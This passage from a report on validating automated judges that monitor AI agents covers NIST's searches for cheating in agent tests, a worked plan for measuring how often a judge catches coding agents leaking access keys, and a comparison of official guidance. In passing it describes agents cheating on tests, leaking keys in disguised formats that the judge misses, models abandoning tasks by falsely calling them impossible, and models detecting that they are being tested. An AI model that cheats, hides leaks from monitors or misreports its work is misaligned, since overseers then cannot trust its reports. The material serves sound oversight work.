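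A broad initial search can make expert review more efficient. When NIST looked for cheating in its agent tests, it began with "overzealous" automated reviewers that used very simple criteria, such as flagging any internet search. In some cases it also gave them the expected solution and had them flag every success reached differently. This produced many false alarms but made the team less likely to overlook a whole type of cheating. A safety team could have experts read a large share of what such a search flags and a smaller random share of everything else, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. The random share is needed because the broad search may also miss some violations.

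Dubois and colleagues recommend that human raters see neither the scanner's verdicts nor the results the researchers expect. This is especially important for experts who recheck unflagged outputs, because they may read less carefully if they know that two earlier checks found nothing. Even then, experts can't find violations that none of them recognises, and their review doesn't settle disagreements about how much risk is acceptable.

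### A validation plan for one severe category

Suppose a company's coding agents perform a million tasks a year, and the company wants a judge to catch any agent that leaks an access key (a password programs use to reach other systems).

The company should first define the violation as an agent putting a working key, or enough of one to reconstruct it, anywhere that people outside the company could read it. Using the key to log in to the intended service doesn't count. Two security engineers should separately apply this definition to a few dozen cases and rewrite it wherever they disagree. Otherwise an ambiguity in the definition will later look like an error by the judge.

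Next, before it sees any results, the company should decide how many misses it can tolerate. If it expects about 100 leaks a year and can tolerate missing five because it replaces its keys every week, the judge must catch at least 95% of them. A company whose keys protect medical records might decide that one missed leak is too many. It would then need other safeguards, because no realistic number of test cases can show that a judge never misses a leak.

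Showing that a judge's sensitivity is above 95% requires testing it on 59 violations if it misses none, or 93 if it misses one. At one leak per 10,000 tasks, the company would have to review about 930,000 ordinary tasks to find 93 leaks. It can collect them faster in a copy of its systems stocked with fake keys. If agents there leak a key in 5% of runs on tempting tasks, 93 leaks take about 1,860 runs, and software can identify most of the leaks. The company should add real past incidents and have its security staff create disguised leaks, such as keys converted into another text format. Nobody who develops the judge should see these cases before the test.

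The company should collect 93 cases for each way a key can leak, since a judge may catch one and miss another. The results might look like this:

| How the key leaked | Caught | Sensitivity | Lower limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in code | 93 of 93 | 100% | 97% |
| Sent in a message | 92 of 93 | 99% | 95% |
| Sent in disguised form | 80 of 93 | 86% | 79% |
| All cases | 265 of 279 | 95% | 92% |

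The overall figure of 95% hides the judge's serious weakness on disguised keys. The figure also depends on the company's choice to test the same number of each kind of leak, and real leaks may not occur in equal numbers. The company could use this judge for the first two kinds, but it would need a better judge or another safeguard for disguised keys.

The company should also report what each of the 14 missed keys would have opened, because leaking a key to customers' records is far more serious than leaking a key to a test server. To claim that the judge catches more than 95% of leaks involving customer records, the company would need at least 59 such cases.

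These cases can't show how often the judge raises false alarms in normal use. To measure this, the company should run the judge on a random sample of ordinary tasks and have engineers check the flags. If it flags 40 of 10,000 tasks and 39 of the flags are wrong, the company can expect about 3,900 false alarms a year. Checking them would take 650 hours at ten minutes each. Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on how damaging a leak would be.

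The company can also search everything its agents send out for exact copies of its own keys, to find natural leaks that the judge missed. This won't find disguised keys, but any leak it finds is real, and the company can check whether the judge flagged it. If natural leaks are harder for the judge to catch than the planted ones, the sensitivities in the table are too high.

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions or starts using a new coding agent, since a new agent may leak keys in ways the old one never did. It can reuse some cases to see whether performance has dropped. But it should add new ones each time, because developers who keep adjusting a judge to the same cases will eventually have a judge that works well mainly on those cases.

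### What official guidance asks for

A network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union has published advice on checking judges, but it covers only part of this plan. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to validate a judge "against human judgements on a representative sample". It also suggests using several judges, calculating agreement between raters and applying prediction-powered inference.

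A representative sample is good for measuring false alarms but poor for measuring how often a judge catches rare violations. If one coding task in 10,000 involves a leak, a sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no leaks.

The International Network's document mainly covers tests of what models can do, such as answering science questions. Wrong answers on these tests are usually common enough for a representative sample to work well. The document explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, of agents, and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which account for much of the use of safety judges.

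The guide by Dubois and colleagues comes closer to the plan. It covers scanners that search AI systems' records for particular behaviours, including refusals, cheating and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

| Step in the plan | International Network | Dubois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Define the violation | Give a precise, operational definition of what the test measures | Define each category in detail, with examples |
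| Fix a tolerable miss rate | No figure, but purpose may favour fewer misses or fewer false alarms | No figure, but set the scanner's threshold by tolerance for each error |
| Collect enough known violations | Use a representative sample with human judgements | Sample every category, review unflagged items, and use synthetic cases if real ones are rare |
| Report errors separately | Report uncertainty, and consider worst-case statistics for risk | Report precision, sensitivity and the full table of counts |
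| Repeat after changes | Combine automated tests with periodic human review | Validate again when the scanner's model changes |

Neither document calls for measuring the share of violations a judge catches at each level of severity. Neither relies mainly on evidence other than human review, although Dubois and colleagues note that software can sometimes establish the truth directly.

Their worked example also shows how easily a validation set can lose its value. They built a scanner for refusals and tested it on 400 labelled samples, where its F1 score was 0.998. While reviewing the results, they noticed that some models abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible, so they widened the definition of a refusal and ran the scanner on the validation set again. The change was sensible, but by then the developers had already seen the cases they were testing on. The International Network warns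 against this when evaluators adjust a model's prompts, and recommends a separate set of items for the final result, which makes sense for judges too.

Other official advice is still at an early stage. The International Network's document builds on draft guidelines from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, described these practices as preliminary and asked for public comments. In the same month, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draw on tests by more than 30 companies.

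Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size for validating a scanner as an open question. They chose to label a quarter of the data in their own example, following earlier work. Labeling a fixed share works poorly when violations are rare. A quarter of 1,000 coding tasks would probably contain no leaks, and a quarter of 1,000,000 tasks would contain about 25, fewer than half of the 59 the company would need.
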